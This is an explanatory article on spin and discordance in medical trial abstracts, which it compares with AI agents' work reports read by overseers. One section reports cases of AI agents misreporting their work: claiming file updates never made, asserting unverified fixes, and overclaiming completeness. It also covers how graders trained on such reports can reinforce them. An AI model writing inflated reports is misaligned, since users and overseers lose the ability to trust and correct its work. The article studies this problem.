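# Spin in Research Abstracts and the Oversight of AI Through Summaries

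## Abstracts, AI work reports and the people who rely on them

An abstract is the short summary at the head of a research paper, written by the paper's own authors. In medicine it often stands in for the whole paper, because a clinician who wants to know whether a treatment helps may read nothing else. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) observed in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* that health professionals in some regions have easy access only to abstracts. Researchers have therefore spent years comparing abstracts with the full papers and looking for spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results show.

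People who supervise AI systems are in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by reading files or running code. It may take hundreds of steps and then finish with a short message about what it did. The person judging the work often starts with that message, and quite often reads nothing else.

### What a trial measures

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants to treatments by chance and compares the outcomes. For assignment to count as random, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the main reporting standard for trials, requires that each participant has a known probability of receiving each treatment and that nobody can predict the next assignment. Doctors left to choose might give a new drug to their healthier patients, which would make the drug look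 more effective than it is. Random assignment removes that choice and lets researchers calculate how large a difference luck alone would tend to produce.

In a hypothetical trial of a migraine drug, researchers randomly assign 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo (a dummy pill). Before the trial begins, they name the one result it is meant to test, which is the share of patients who have no migraine in the fourth week. This is the primary outcome. Researchers normally also use it to work out how many patients they need. In this trial, they also measure secondary outcomes, such as sleep and days off work.

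In the fourth week 60 of the 100 patients on the drug have no migraine, against 50 of the 100 on placebo. The difference is 10 percentage points. Another 200 patients would almost certainly have given a somewhat different figure, so researchers report a range alongside it, the confidence interval. A common approximation for two proportions is:

difference ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

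Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The invented trial gives 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100), or 0.10 ± 0.137, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to +23.7 percentage points. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true difference. The data from this one trial are compatible both with a drug that spares nearly a quarter of patients their migraines and with a drug slightly worse than a dummy pill.

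The interval includes zero, so the result is non-significant, meaning that the measured difference is too uncertain to rule out no difference by the usual threshold. If the drug did nothing, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would still turn up in roughly 15% of such trials, which is above the customary cut-off of 5%. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* points out that this cut-off is arbitrary.

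None of this means that the drug failed. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, complains that many biologists still read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, although the conventional test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. An honest summary of the migraine trial would be that it did not settle whether the drug works, but many authors will be reluctant to open their paper with that after years of effort.

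### Spin and discordance

The researchers could make the result sound better by calling the ten-point difference "encouraging" or describing a "trend toward improvement". *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* records both phrases from real cancer trials with non-significant results. The researchers could also lead with sleep, if sleep came out well. At least one outcome usually does. If a drug has no effect and researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold, in either direction, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An abstract written this way may contain no false statement, but its readers will still believe that the trial favoured the drug.

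Much of the later work on spin relies on a definition from Isabelle Boutron and colleagues in 2010, which Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) quote in full in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. It covers reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present a treatment as beneficial despite a non-significant primary outcome, or that distract the reader from non-significant results. Other researchers also apply the word to causal claims from studies that could not show a cause, and to advice that extends well beyond the patients studied. Counts of spin therefore depend a good deal on which definition researchers use.

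Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, consider it almost impossible to tell whether an author misunderstood the statistics, copied a common habit, acted unconsciously or set out to mislead. The test for spin is therefore based only on the wording and the results. This makes it convenient for judging text written by an AI model, whose intentions are even harder to determine.

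Discordance is a different fault: a difference in facts or conclusions between an abstract and its full text, the complete paper. Finding it takes no view about what the results justify. One lays the two documents next to each other and looks for places where they disagree. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, show that researchers have set the bar at various heights. Some count any figure in the abstract that differs from the paper or does not appear there. Others separate minor differences, such as a changed title, from major ones, such as a changed primary outcome. (Some authors also use the word "discordance" for a gap between a study's results and the interpretation of them, which is really a kind of spin.)

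The migraine trial shows that spin and discordance can occur separately or together. If the paper's discussion section describes a "promising trend" and the abstract repeats the phrase, the abstract has spin but no discordance. Li and colleagues also note that spin can be the same in content and strength in both places. If a typing slip turns 200 patients into 220, the abstract is discordant, but the error doesn't favour the drug. If the paper reports that the primary outcome was non-significant while the abstract concludes that the drug prevents migraine, the abstract has both faults.

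Readers can detect discordance between an abstract and its paper by comparing the figures in each. Reading the full paper helps less with spin that runs throughout it, unless readers skip the interpretation and go to the tables of results.

### Agents, records and work reports

An agent works in a loop. If a user asks it to repair a program, for example, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The record is the stored log of these actions and their results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a transcript and includes in it the outputs, the tool calls, the model's reasoning and the intermediate results. It is also called a "trace" or "trajectory". The work report is the agent's message telling the user what it did and found.

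An AI agent's report can be plainly wrong about the work it did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a user who found that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported that it had. The agent had defined the necessary function but never called it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code meant to create the tables at start-up and reported that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. It re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The code was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but it reported that the edit solved the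 problem without having established this.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaim" for a statement in a work report that the agent's own record contradicts. The test does not require a guess about intent or depend on the quality of the work. An agent that reads half the files and reports having read half has not overclaimed. A misleading report is a report on incomplete work that either claims completeness or does not mention the gap. Yang and colleagues use a broader term, "unfaithful", which also includes claims that the record does not support but does not contradict.

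The medical vocabulary fits these cases fairly well, though not perfectly. A checker finds an overclaim the same way as discordance, by comparing a short account with a long one. But an overclaim always makes the work look more complete than it was, while a discordance such as a mistyped sample size may not. A report that doesn't mention the unread files is closer to spin by selection, since every sentence in it can be true.

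### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer is a person or AI model that decides whether to accept, correct or reward an agent's work. The most familiar overseer is the user. According to Yang and colleagues, software developers increasingly hand over a task, do something else, and come back to a report, which they use to decide what to accept and what to look into. If the report is wrong, they may build on work that nobody did. The user is also the overseer most like a clinician reading an abstract, since both are busy, competent and able in principle to open the longer document.

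Evaluators set test tasks for AI agents and score the attempts, for instance to compare one agent with another. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), there are now too many records for humans to grade them all, so evaluators use a second AI model to predict whether the agent succeeded. Even with the whole record as input, this judge may give credit based on the agent's own account of success, and a failed attempt is then scored as a pass.

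The last overseer is an AI model that grades work during training, and its decisions affect more than the work being graded. Training gives each attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses a simple version in which a model answering short factual questions receives 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". A wrong answer that the grader accepts therefore receives as much as a right one. The same holds for work reports, so a grader that accepts false reports may train the model to write more of them, whereas a user who believes a false report loses one piece of work.

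### The two chains side by side

| | Medicine | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Trial | Task |
| The long account | Full text of the paper | Record |
| The short account | Abstract | Work report |
| Writer of the short account | The researchers who ran the trial | The agent that did the task |
| Reader who must decide | Clinician | Overseer: user, evaluator or AI grader |

In both columns, whoever did the work also writes the summary and stands to gain if the work looks successful. The rows do not match exactly. For example, researchers write their paper themselves, while software logs the agent's record automatically.

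Researchers have a clear incentive to spin their results. Boutron and Ravaud write that researchers' careers depend on how many papers they publish and how often they are cited, and that editors and reviewers are more interested in statistically significant effects. They even question whether the people who ran an experiment should interpret it, and suggest that dispassionate colleagues do so from the methods and results alone.

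An AI model has no career, so it "gains" only in the sense that training strengthens whatever earned reward. If graders score a report that looks complete above one that admits a gap, training will push the model towards reports that look complete, whether or not it has anything like a wish to impress. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the behaviour one would then expect, with AI systems overselling their work and playing down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. It reports one practitioner's experience and does not measure how often this happens.

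How much an overseer misses by reading only the summary depends on how often summaries mislead and how often readers notice. Medical researchers have measured both for abstracts. Measurements for AI work reports are much newer, and most concern agents that write software.

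## How authors spin an abstract, and how often

Authors spin abstracts with a small set of techniques, which they often combine. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 reports, 11 of which had more than one kind. Many of the examples below come from *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015), which covers studies that evaluated treatments without randomly assigning patients.

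### The techniques

When the primary outcome is disappointing, authors can lead with a secondary outcome or a subgroup that did better. One myeloma trial changed its design midway and could no longer assess its primary outcome. Its abstract focused on the 51.7% of patients whose cancer responded and called the treatment "encouraging", although progression-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer getting worse, was only 4.4 months. Another myeloma report highlighted a "trend to higher response" in an exploratory subgroup. Authors can also omit unfavorable results. Chiu and colleagues cite a review of 43 wound-care trials with no clear primary outcome. At least one non-significant result appeared in the main text of 32 trials, but in only 12 of the abstracts.

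Some authors compare patients with their own earlier state instead of with the control group. Everyone in the invented migraine trial had migraines to begin with, so an abstract could truthfully report that 60% of patients on the drug were free of them by the fourth week, and leave out that 50% of patients on the dummy pill were too. People often enter a trial when they are at their worst and then get better anyway, and the control group shows how much of the improvement would have happened without the drug. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) reports many conclusions of this type. Nearly all the trials it covered involved patients with neurological conditions such as stroke, who may recover some movement whatever the treatment.

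Authors may also treat a non-significant result as proof that two treatments are equally good. In a study of 352 heart-valve patients, 20-year survival was 69.3% with mechanical valves and 56.6% with biological ones, and the authors called mortality "statistically similar". The confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates ran from 0.79 to 1.86, which is consistent with a modest advantage for one type of valve or a large advantage for the other. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. Chiu and colleagues report that claiming equivalence from a non-significant result was the most common form of spin in several reviews of trials designed to show that one treatment was better.

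Harms are easy to leave out of a short text. One abstract described an overnight switch between two Parkinson's drugs as "well tolerated", although 45 of the 116 patients had adverse events (unwanted medical events during a study) and 13 stopped treatment because of them.

Causal wording counts as spin when the study could not show a cause. Researchers who gave the antiviral drug valacyclovir to ten patients wrote that it "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis", an inflammation at the back of the eye. They had no comparison group to show how many patients would have recovered without the drug. In studies like this one, Lazarus and colleagues flagged words such as "effective" and "improve" and phrases such as "this study shows that". They accepted a plain statement that patients improved after treatment.

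Abstracts can also spin results through word choice. Surgeons reported "excellent surgical performance", and a study of 662 patients described a non-significant result as "a tendency towards lower all-cause mortality". Enthusiasm can also appear as advice. After following 109 patients, one team wrote that "one should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy", an operation to cut and realign a bone, "in difficult cases".

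### One abstract in two versions

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) tested two hormone treatments in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The median was longer with fulvestrant (5.4 months) than with anastrozole (3.4 months), but a median is only one point on each group's curve. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression over the whole follow-up, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Fulvestrant might therefore lower the rate of progression by as much as 26% or raise it by as much as 14%, so the difference was not statistically significant.

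A team led by Isabelle Boutron later rewrote this abstract and 29 others from cancer trials for an experiment on how spin affects readers. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints both versions with the drug names masked. The rewriters kept each neutral version within 25 words of the original, so they had to make cuts to fit in whatever they restored.

| | Published abstract | Neutral version |
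|---|---|---|
| Time to progression (primary outcome) | Fulvestrant "as effective as" anastrozole | Fulvestrant "not more effective than" anastrozole |
| Time to treatment failure | Absent | 4.6 against 3.3 months, non-significant |
| Deaths | Absent | 35.4% against 33.5% |
| Clinical benefit rate | 42.2% against 36.1%, non-significant | Absent |
| Median duration of response, responders only | 19.0 against 10.8 months | Absent |
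| Conclusion | "At least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" fulvestrant | "Not more effective" |

The two restored outcomes offer little support for fulvestrant. The difference in time to treatment failure was not significant, and slightly more patients had died in the fulvestrant group, though that difference is far too small to mean much. The deleted figures had all favoured fulvestrant. Tumours responded in 17.5% of patients in each group, but the clinical benefit rate also counts patients whose disease stayed stable for 24 weeks, and it was six percentage points higher with fulvestrant. The figure of 19.0 months for fulvestrant against 10.8 covers only the patients who responded, about 70 people in all. The 400 women were randomly assigned to their treatments, but the responders were not a random selection, so comparing them loses the protection of randomisation.

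The rewriters also deleted a closing sentence that presented fulvestrant as an additional treatment option. They kept the one secondary outcome with a significant result, a comparison of response duration across all patients, because a neutral abstract can report a favorable result. They also kept "both treatments were well tolerated", which a stricter reader would flag because neither version gives figures for side effects.

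### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues made the first systematic count in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). From 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, they kept the 72 with a non-significant result for a clearly identified primary outcome. Two readers checked each report using a standard form. Spin appeared in the results section of 37.5% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58.3% (confidence interval 46% to 70%). In nearly a quarter of the abstracts, the conclusions dealt only with how well the treatment worked. Thirteen of the 72 titles also had spin. Spin was somewhat less common in the main text, where it appeared in half of the conclusions.

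Later counts have often been higher. Lazarus and colleagues found at least one kind of spin in 107 of 128 abstracts (84%). They rated 48% of all the abstracts as having a high level of spin in the conclusions, meaning the conclusions contained no expression of uncertainty and no call for further trials. Tier and colleagues assessed 160 randomised trials of robotic physiotherapy and found spin in 97% of the abstracts. The most common faults were not mentioning adverse events (90%) and interpreting non-significant primary outcomes enthusiastically (77%).

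Tier and colleagues note that earlier counts of spin in various fields of health research range from 3% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count. We therefore can't conclude from the three numbers above that spin is getting worse, or that physiotherapists are less honest than other researchers.

### Why the rates differ so much

The measured rate of spin depends heavily on which trials are counted. Authors with a significant primary outcome have less to disguise, so including their reports lowers the rate. In the myeloma study, 64% of the reports with a non-significant primary outcome had spin, against 20% of those with a significant one, and the overall figure of 35% mostly reflects the mix of the two. Chiu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compiled many counts. The median for abstracts of trials testing whether one treatment was better than another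 was 16%, based on only two counts, but it was 60.5% in five counts restricted to non-significant results. The 58% from 2010 is therefore an estimate for trials that did not get the result their authors were probably hoping for, and it does not apply to medical abstracts in general.

Researchers also count different faults. Lazarus and colleagues counted causal language, which would usually be acceptable in a randomised trial, and found it in more than half the abstracts they read. Tier and colleagues used a checklist of seven items, and an abstract failed one of them if it did not mention adverse events, even if none had occurred. They argue that readers need to know a treatment is safe, which is reasonable, but not mentioning harms is a milder fault than falsely claiming a benefit. Without that item the rate would still be at least 77%, because that many abstracts had the enthusiastic readings.

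The raters applied a harsher rule to the roughly 28% of robotic trials that named no primary outcome, treating every outcome as primary. Some trials had more than 16 outcomes, which few authors could fit into a 250-word abstract. Tier and colleagues concede that they were perhaps "overly stringent".

The remaining source of variation is the raters. Studies of spin normally have two people judge each abstract separately and then settle their differences by discussion. They report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the robotics study, kappa was 0.78 for whether an abstract mentioned adverse events, which is nearly a factual question, but only 0.35 for whether the authors had interpreted a non-significant result too enthusiastically. The two raters initially disagreed on the latter for more than a quarter of the abstracts. Raters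 might also be influenced by what they expect to find. According to Chiu and colleagues, only 2 of 34 studies hid details such as the author, journal or funder from the raters.

Two careful studies of heart trials reached very different estimates of how often abstracts contain spin. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 48% of abstract conclusions. Roberts, in *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports*, found it in 27% of abstracts. The first figure covers only the conclusions, and the gap widens when the two studies are compared on the same measure.

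| | Khan and colleagues | Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Years of publication | 2015–2017 | 2017 |
| Trials, all with non-significant primary outcomes | 93 | 66 |
| Spin anywhere in the abstract | 57% | 27% |
| Spin in the abstract's results section | 41% | 11% |
| Spin in the abstract's conclusions | 48% | 24% |

Both studies used the 2010 definition and had two people rate every abstract. Roberts searched the six journals that Khan and colleagues used, plus four more. The gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of trials, since the formula used for the migraine trial gives it a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 44 points.

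The most plausible explanation is that the two teams drew the line in different places. Khan and colleagues classed most of the spin they found in conclusions as low-level, as when authors admitted that the primary outcome was non-significant but still stressed something favourable. Another team could easily decide not to count such cases as spin. Khan and colleagues report a respectable kappa of 0.73 for abstract conclusions, but it measures agreement between two people who had worked from the same briefing, so it cannot show whether a different pair would have agreed with them.

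Most of these counts also describe abstracts from before AI writing tools were common. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares how often telltale words now appear in papers with how often one would expect them in human writing. It estimates that by the end of 2025 authors had used a language model in 89% of the papers in PubMed Central, a large online archive. This could have raised or lowered the rate of spin, since a model might add words like "promising" or tone down a claim.

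### Funding and other suspected causes

Money is an obvious possible motive for spin. Companies that sell a treatment gain from a favourable abstract, and at least one has left evidence of trying to get one. Chiu and colleagues describe an internal email from the makers of the drug gabapentin about a comparison in which two of five studies made the overall result look worse. The email's writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

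Yet counts of spin show no consistent link with industry funding. Chiu and colleagues combined seven analyses covering 1,110 studies and found that spin was 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies as in others (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). Results also differ among the heart studies. Roberts found spin in 8 of 19 industry-funded trials and in none of the 16 publicly funded ones. Khan and colleagues found less spin in industry-funded trials than in nonprofit ones, though funding was not significantly associated with the level of spin. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025), a study of 66 allergy and immunology trials, found spin in 48% of industry-funded reports and 53% of publicly funded ones.

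The myeloma trials suggest how such comparisons can mislead. Two-thirds of the reports with only nonprofit funding had spin, compared with about a quarter of those with industry money. But 30 of the 37 trials funded by companies alone had met their primary outcome, compared with 5 of the 12 nonprofit ones, so the nonprofit researchers more often had a disappointing result to write up. Once the analysis adjusted for this and other differences, funding no longer predicted spin.

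A non-significant primary outcome was also the only factor that Chiu and colleagues found to be linked to spin in several studies, but those studies differed too much to combine into one estimate. The evidence for other factors is weaker. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 10 of 12 reports from one journal and in fewer than half of those from two others, but the numbers are small. Tier and colleagues found slightly less spin in better-conducted trials and no relation between spin and the length of the abstract, which counts against the common excuse that authors run out of space.

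The pattern fits the incentives described earlier, since researchers of every kind benefit from positive findings. It does not prove that those incentives cause spin, because hardly any of these studies could compare researchers with and without such incentives.

### What a neutral abstract should say

Judging whether an abstract is spun requires a standard for what an unspun one would say, and researchers disagree about that standard. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined 50 trials with non-significant primary outcomes from four leading medical journals, looking for misinterpretation in either direction. Only two abstracts concluded that one treatment was better. Another 28 (56%) concluded that there was no difference between the treatments, 19 stated only that the difference was not significant, and one acknowledged that the result was uncertain.

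A non-significant result shows neither that a treatment works nor that it makes no difference. Hemming and colleagues give the example of ORBITA, a trial of 230 patients with chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. Half had a procedure to widen the artery and half had a sham procedure. The real procedure added 16.6 seconds to the time patients could exercise, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that range. They nevertheless concluded in the abstract that the procedure "did not increase exercise time by more than the effect of a placebo".

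Hemming and colleagues did not check each confidence interval against the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, so some of the 28 conclusions may have been right. If a trial is large enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit, its authors can fairly say that the treatment makes no important difference. Only one of the 50 abstracts based its conclusion on the range of effects in the confidence interval, and three drew on other evidence.

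The neutral breast cancer abstract has the same problem. It concludes that fulvestrant was "not more effective", which is almost the same as "was no more effective than placebo", a phrase that Hemming and colleagues list under "no difference". Both this conclusion and the published wording, "as effective as", treat an uncertain result as settled. They differ mainly in tone. Against an established drug, "as effective as" sounds like a success and "not more effective than" sounds like a failure, although a hazard ratio between 0.74 and 1.14 supports neither.

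The usual definition of spin covers only statements that favour the treatment, so counts of spin leave out abstracts that wrongly dismiss a useful drug. The definition also affects experiments that compare readers of spun and neutral abstracts, because the neutral version may be too negative, and this may account for part of any difference between the two groups.

"No significant difference" is also a poor solution. It is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how large a benefit or harm remains possible. Hemming and colleagues, who suspect that some editors insist on the phrase to prevent spin, suggest short additions such as "the findings do not rule out a positive effect". For the breast cancer trial, which had 400 patients, a fair conclusion might be that it did not settle which drug delays progression longer, and that fulvestrant could be moderately better or slightly worse. This is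 only a few words longer than the first sentence of the published conclusion.

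## Where abstracts and other short versions depart from the full paper

Counting the spin in an abstract does not show whether the abstract distorted its paper or repeated a distortion already in it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to open the full text, because reading it won't correct a distortion that it also contains. Studies of discordance come closer to separating the two cases because they compare the abstract with the full paper.

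### How researchers measure discordance

Checking an abstract against its paper is simple but slow. A rater looks in the full text for each item in the abstract, such as the number of patients or the main result. In more careful studies, a second rater repeats some or all of the work. In *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) looked for data that differed from the body of the paper, ignoring differences due to correct rounding, or that did not appear there, even in a table or figure. A second examiner checked 42 of their 264 articles and agreed with the first on 38, a kappa of 0.81, which raters rarely reach when judging spin.

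Conclusions are harder to compare than figures, because two differently worded conclusions can mean the same thing. In *Discordance Between Conclusions Stated in the Abstract and Conclusions in the Article*, Altwairgi, Booth and colleagues (2012) scored each conclusion from 1 (strong support for the standard treatment) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strong support for the new one). They called a paper discordant if the conclusions in its abstract and body scored at least two points apart. In *Do Abstracts of Articles in Major Journals Contain the Same Information*, Graber, Dachs and Endres (2013) judged this study generally well done, but noted that the raters presumably knew its hypothesis, which could have biased their scores.

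Researchers who grade mismatches as minor or major define the terms differently. Among the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, one in infectious diseases counted a mismatch as major if a number differed by 10% or if a result gained or lost statistical significance. A veterinary study called a difference minor if it would not change the overall clinical approach, so a large difference in the number of animals could still be minor.

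Software cannot yet replace the raters. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) ran four automatic measures on 10,000 biomedical abstracts. One, which checks each sentence for factual errors, gave an average score of 0.85 out of 1 but worked on only 5,775 of the abstracts. The measures often gave conflicting results about which abstracts were good. The researchers had also removed tables and figures from the papers, so a correct number that appeared only in a table could look unsupported.

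### Conference abstracts and later papers

The review by Li and colleagues, the most widely used summary of this research, covers 17 studies. Levels of inconsistency ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. In the four studies that separated major inconsistencies from minor ones, the median level of major inconsistency was 19%. Some items were inconsistent much more often than others.

| Item | Major inconsistency | Any inconsistency, by study |
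|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 37% | 17–78% |
| Primary outcome | 14–28% | 4–28% |
| Main results | 19% | 13–41% |
| Conclusions | 6% | 5–35% |

Neither median describes ordinary journal abstracts, because 11 of the 17 studies, including all four behind the 19%, compared conference abstracts with the full papers published later. Researchers often present a trial at a conference before it has finished, so part of the gap comes from new data. The 78% figure, for example, is the share of cancer conference abstracts that reported a different number of patients analysed than the later paper did.

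If new data explain much of the gap, the gap should grow with the delay before publication, and some evidence suggests that it does. In an orthopaedic study, the odds of an inconsistency rose by half with each additional month. In the infectious disease study, they rose by about three-quarters with each additional year, though that result was not quite significant. The two estimates differ greatly in size (an increase of half every month compounds to about 130-fold in a year), so only their direction is informative. A long delay can also mean that several journals rejected the paper and that the authors rewrote it each time.

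The conclusions usually stay the same even when the numbers change. *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* compared 77 conference abstracts on bowel disease trials with the full papers that followed. The number of patients assigned to each treatment matched in 48, differed in 14 and was missing from the abstract in 15. Outcome figures matched in only 39, but the authors' conclusions matched in 75. None of the papers explained why anything had changed, so readers can't tell whether a change was a routine update or was made because it suited the authors.

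### Abstracts and their own papers

New data cannot explain a mismatch between an abstract and the full text of the same paper. Pitkin and colleagues looked for such mismatches in six leading general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 104 of 264 abstracts (39%) contained data that conflicted with the paper or did not appear in it. The share ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals. Of the 104 abstracts, 75 had conflicting data and 54 had data absent from the paper, including 25 that had both faults.

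Many of these errors were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" where the paper described 44, of whom 42 had agreed to take part. A few were serious, such as an abstract that gave 15-year survival as 48% when the paper gave 58%. That error made the outlook seem worse, and the study does not report whether the errors as a whole tended to make the treatments look better. Most of them could as easily have come from carelessness as from ambition.

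Other checks of figures gave broadly similar results. Peacock, Peters and Peacock, in *How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*, found 8 of 20 trial abstracts deficient in some way, although 19 stated the primary outcome correctly. Kamel and El-Sobky (2023), in *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, compared 55 papers on children's orthopaedics with their abstracts and found conflicting figures about the patients or their disease in 11%. They also recorded an "inconsistency" in 71% because the abstract left out rules the paper gave for including or excluding patients. An abstract has to leave out most of the paper, so the 71% reflects the checklist more than the authors' reporting.

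Some high estimates of how often abstracts depart from their papers rest on loose definitions. In their 2021 review, *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues excluded conference abstracts and reported that between 7% and 98% of abstracts were inconsistent with their papers. But the 98% is the share of abstracts on low back pain with at least one item of spin, whether or not the paper had the same spin. Some of the other percentages come from a faulty conversion. In a study of 350 surgical trials, the odds of statistical significance were three times as high for outcomes in the abstracts as for outcomes in the full texts. The reviewers divided this odds ratio by one plus itself and reported the result as 75% of abstracts being inconsistent. The same formula would convert an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference, to 50%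 inconsistent. The original odds ratio is more informative, since it suggests that authors favor significant outcomes when they have room for only a few.

For a clinician, a changed conclusion matters more than a wrong patient count. The same-paper studies that isolate conclusions agree surprisingly well.

| Field | Papers | Abstract's conclusion departs from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer drugs | 114 | 10% |
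| Lumbar spine surgery | 40 | 10% |
| Rheumatology | 144 | 7% |
| Tinnitus | 87 | 13% (stronger in the abstract) |

The spine and rheumatology figures come from the review by Nascimento and colleagues. In the lung cancer study, 9 of the 11 discordant abstracts favoured the new treatment more than the full paper did. This is a small sample, and if discordant abstracts were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Graber and colleagues reported that the prestigious journals did no better than the others.

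The figure for tinnitus, a ringing or other noise in the ears with no outside source, comes from *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* (Velde, van Heteren and colleagues, 2021). Of the 87 reports, 65 had some kind of spin, but only 11 had an abstract that drew a stronger conclusion than the full text. Conclusions were positive in 69% of the abstracts and 68% of the full texts, although only 32% of the trials had a clearly significant primary outcome. Reading the paper's own conclusion would therefore rarely have corrected a positive impression from the abstract.

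How strongly a paper states its main result also varies by section. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked a language model to rate the strength of that statement in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 papers. The discussion was the most cautious section in six of eight journals. The abstract was the boldest in the healthcare journal, but the conclusions section was sometimes the boldest elsewhere. The study did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, because it aimed to learn how a language model would read the text. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that reading a paper's last paragraph is a useful check on its abstract.

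### Press releases and infographics

Many people never read the abstract. They read a news story based on a press release, or look at an infographic, a one-page visual summary that journals share online. If shortening itself causes distortion, these versions should be more distorted than the abstract.

*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) examined 70 trials with a press release on EurekAlert!, a website where journals and universities post science news. Pairs of raters found spin in 28 of the abstract conclusions (40%) and 33 of the press releases (47%). The release had spin in 93% of cases where the abstract's conclusion did, and in 17% where it did not. After adjustment for sample size and type of journal, spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release. The risk was 5.6 times as high when the abstract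 had spin (confidence interval 2.8 to 11). Neither industry funding nor having a press officer write the release made a clear difference.

Of the 33 releases with spin, 26 followed an abstract that already had it, and 7 introduced it. Journalists mostly passed on the spin they received. Of the 41 trials for which the raters found news stories, 17 had abstracts with spin, and for 16 of those the same spin appeared in both the release and the news. The study did not look for spin in the body of the papers, so it cannot show whether the distortion began in the abstract or earlier.

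Press releases left out a lot of information. Only 34% mentioned safety, only 14% mentioned the study's limitations, and 41% described the primary outcome without giving any numbers.

*Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared spin in the infographics, abstracts and full texts of 119 trials from highly ranked journals. Each trial had a non-significant primary outcome, and two raters looked for spin in all three versions.

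| | Infographic | Abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any spin | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Spin in the results | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Spin in the conclusions | 20% | 24% | 26% |

Spin in the results becomes more common as the text gets shorter. Infographics had statistically significantly more of it than abstracts or full texts, but the difference between abstracts and full texts was not significant. An infographic might show two bars of different heights but omit that the difference was non-significant. The full text has room for every outcome, so its results section can less easily mislead by leaving some out. Spin in the conclusions did not follow this pattern and was, if anything, slightly more common in full texts. A conclusion is only a sentence or two in any version, so authors have little to cut and can repeat it.

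The equal totals for abstracts and full texts could still hide a lot of movement, with some authors adding spin to the abstract and others removing it. Muller and colleagues do not print that breakdown in the article itself, but they report that spin in the full text multiplied the odds of spin in the abstract by 39.7. Together with the totals, only one set of whole numbers fits this odds ratio:

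| | Spin in the abstract | No spin in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Spin in the full text | 24 | 7 |
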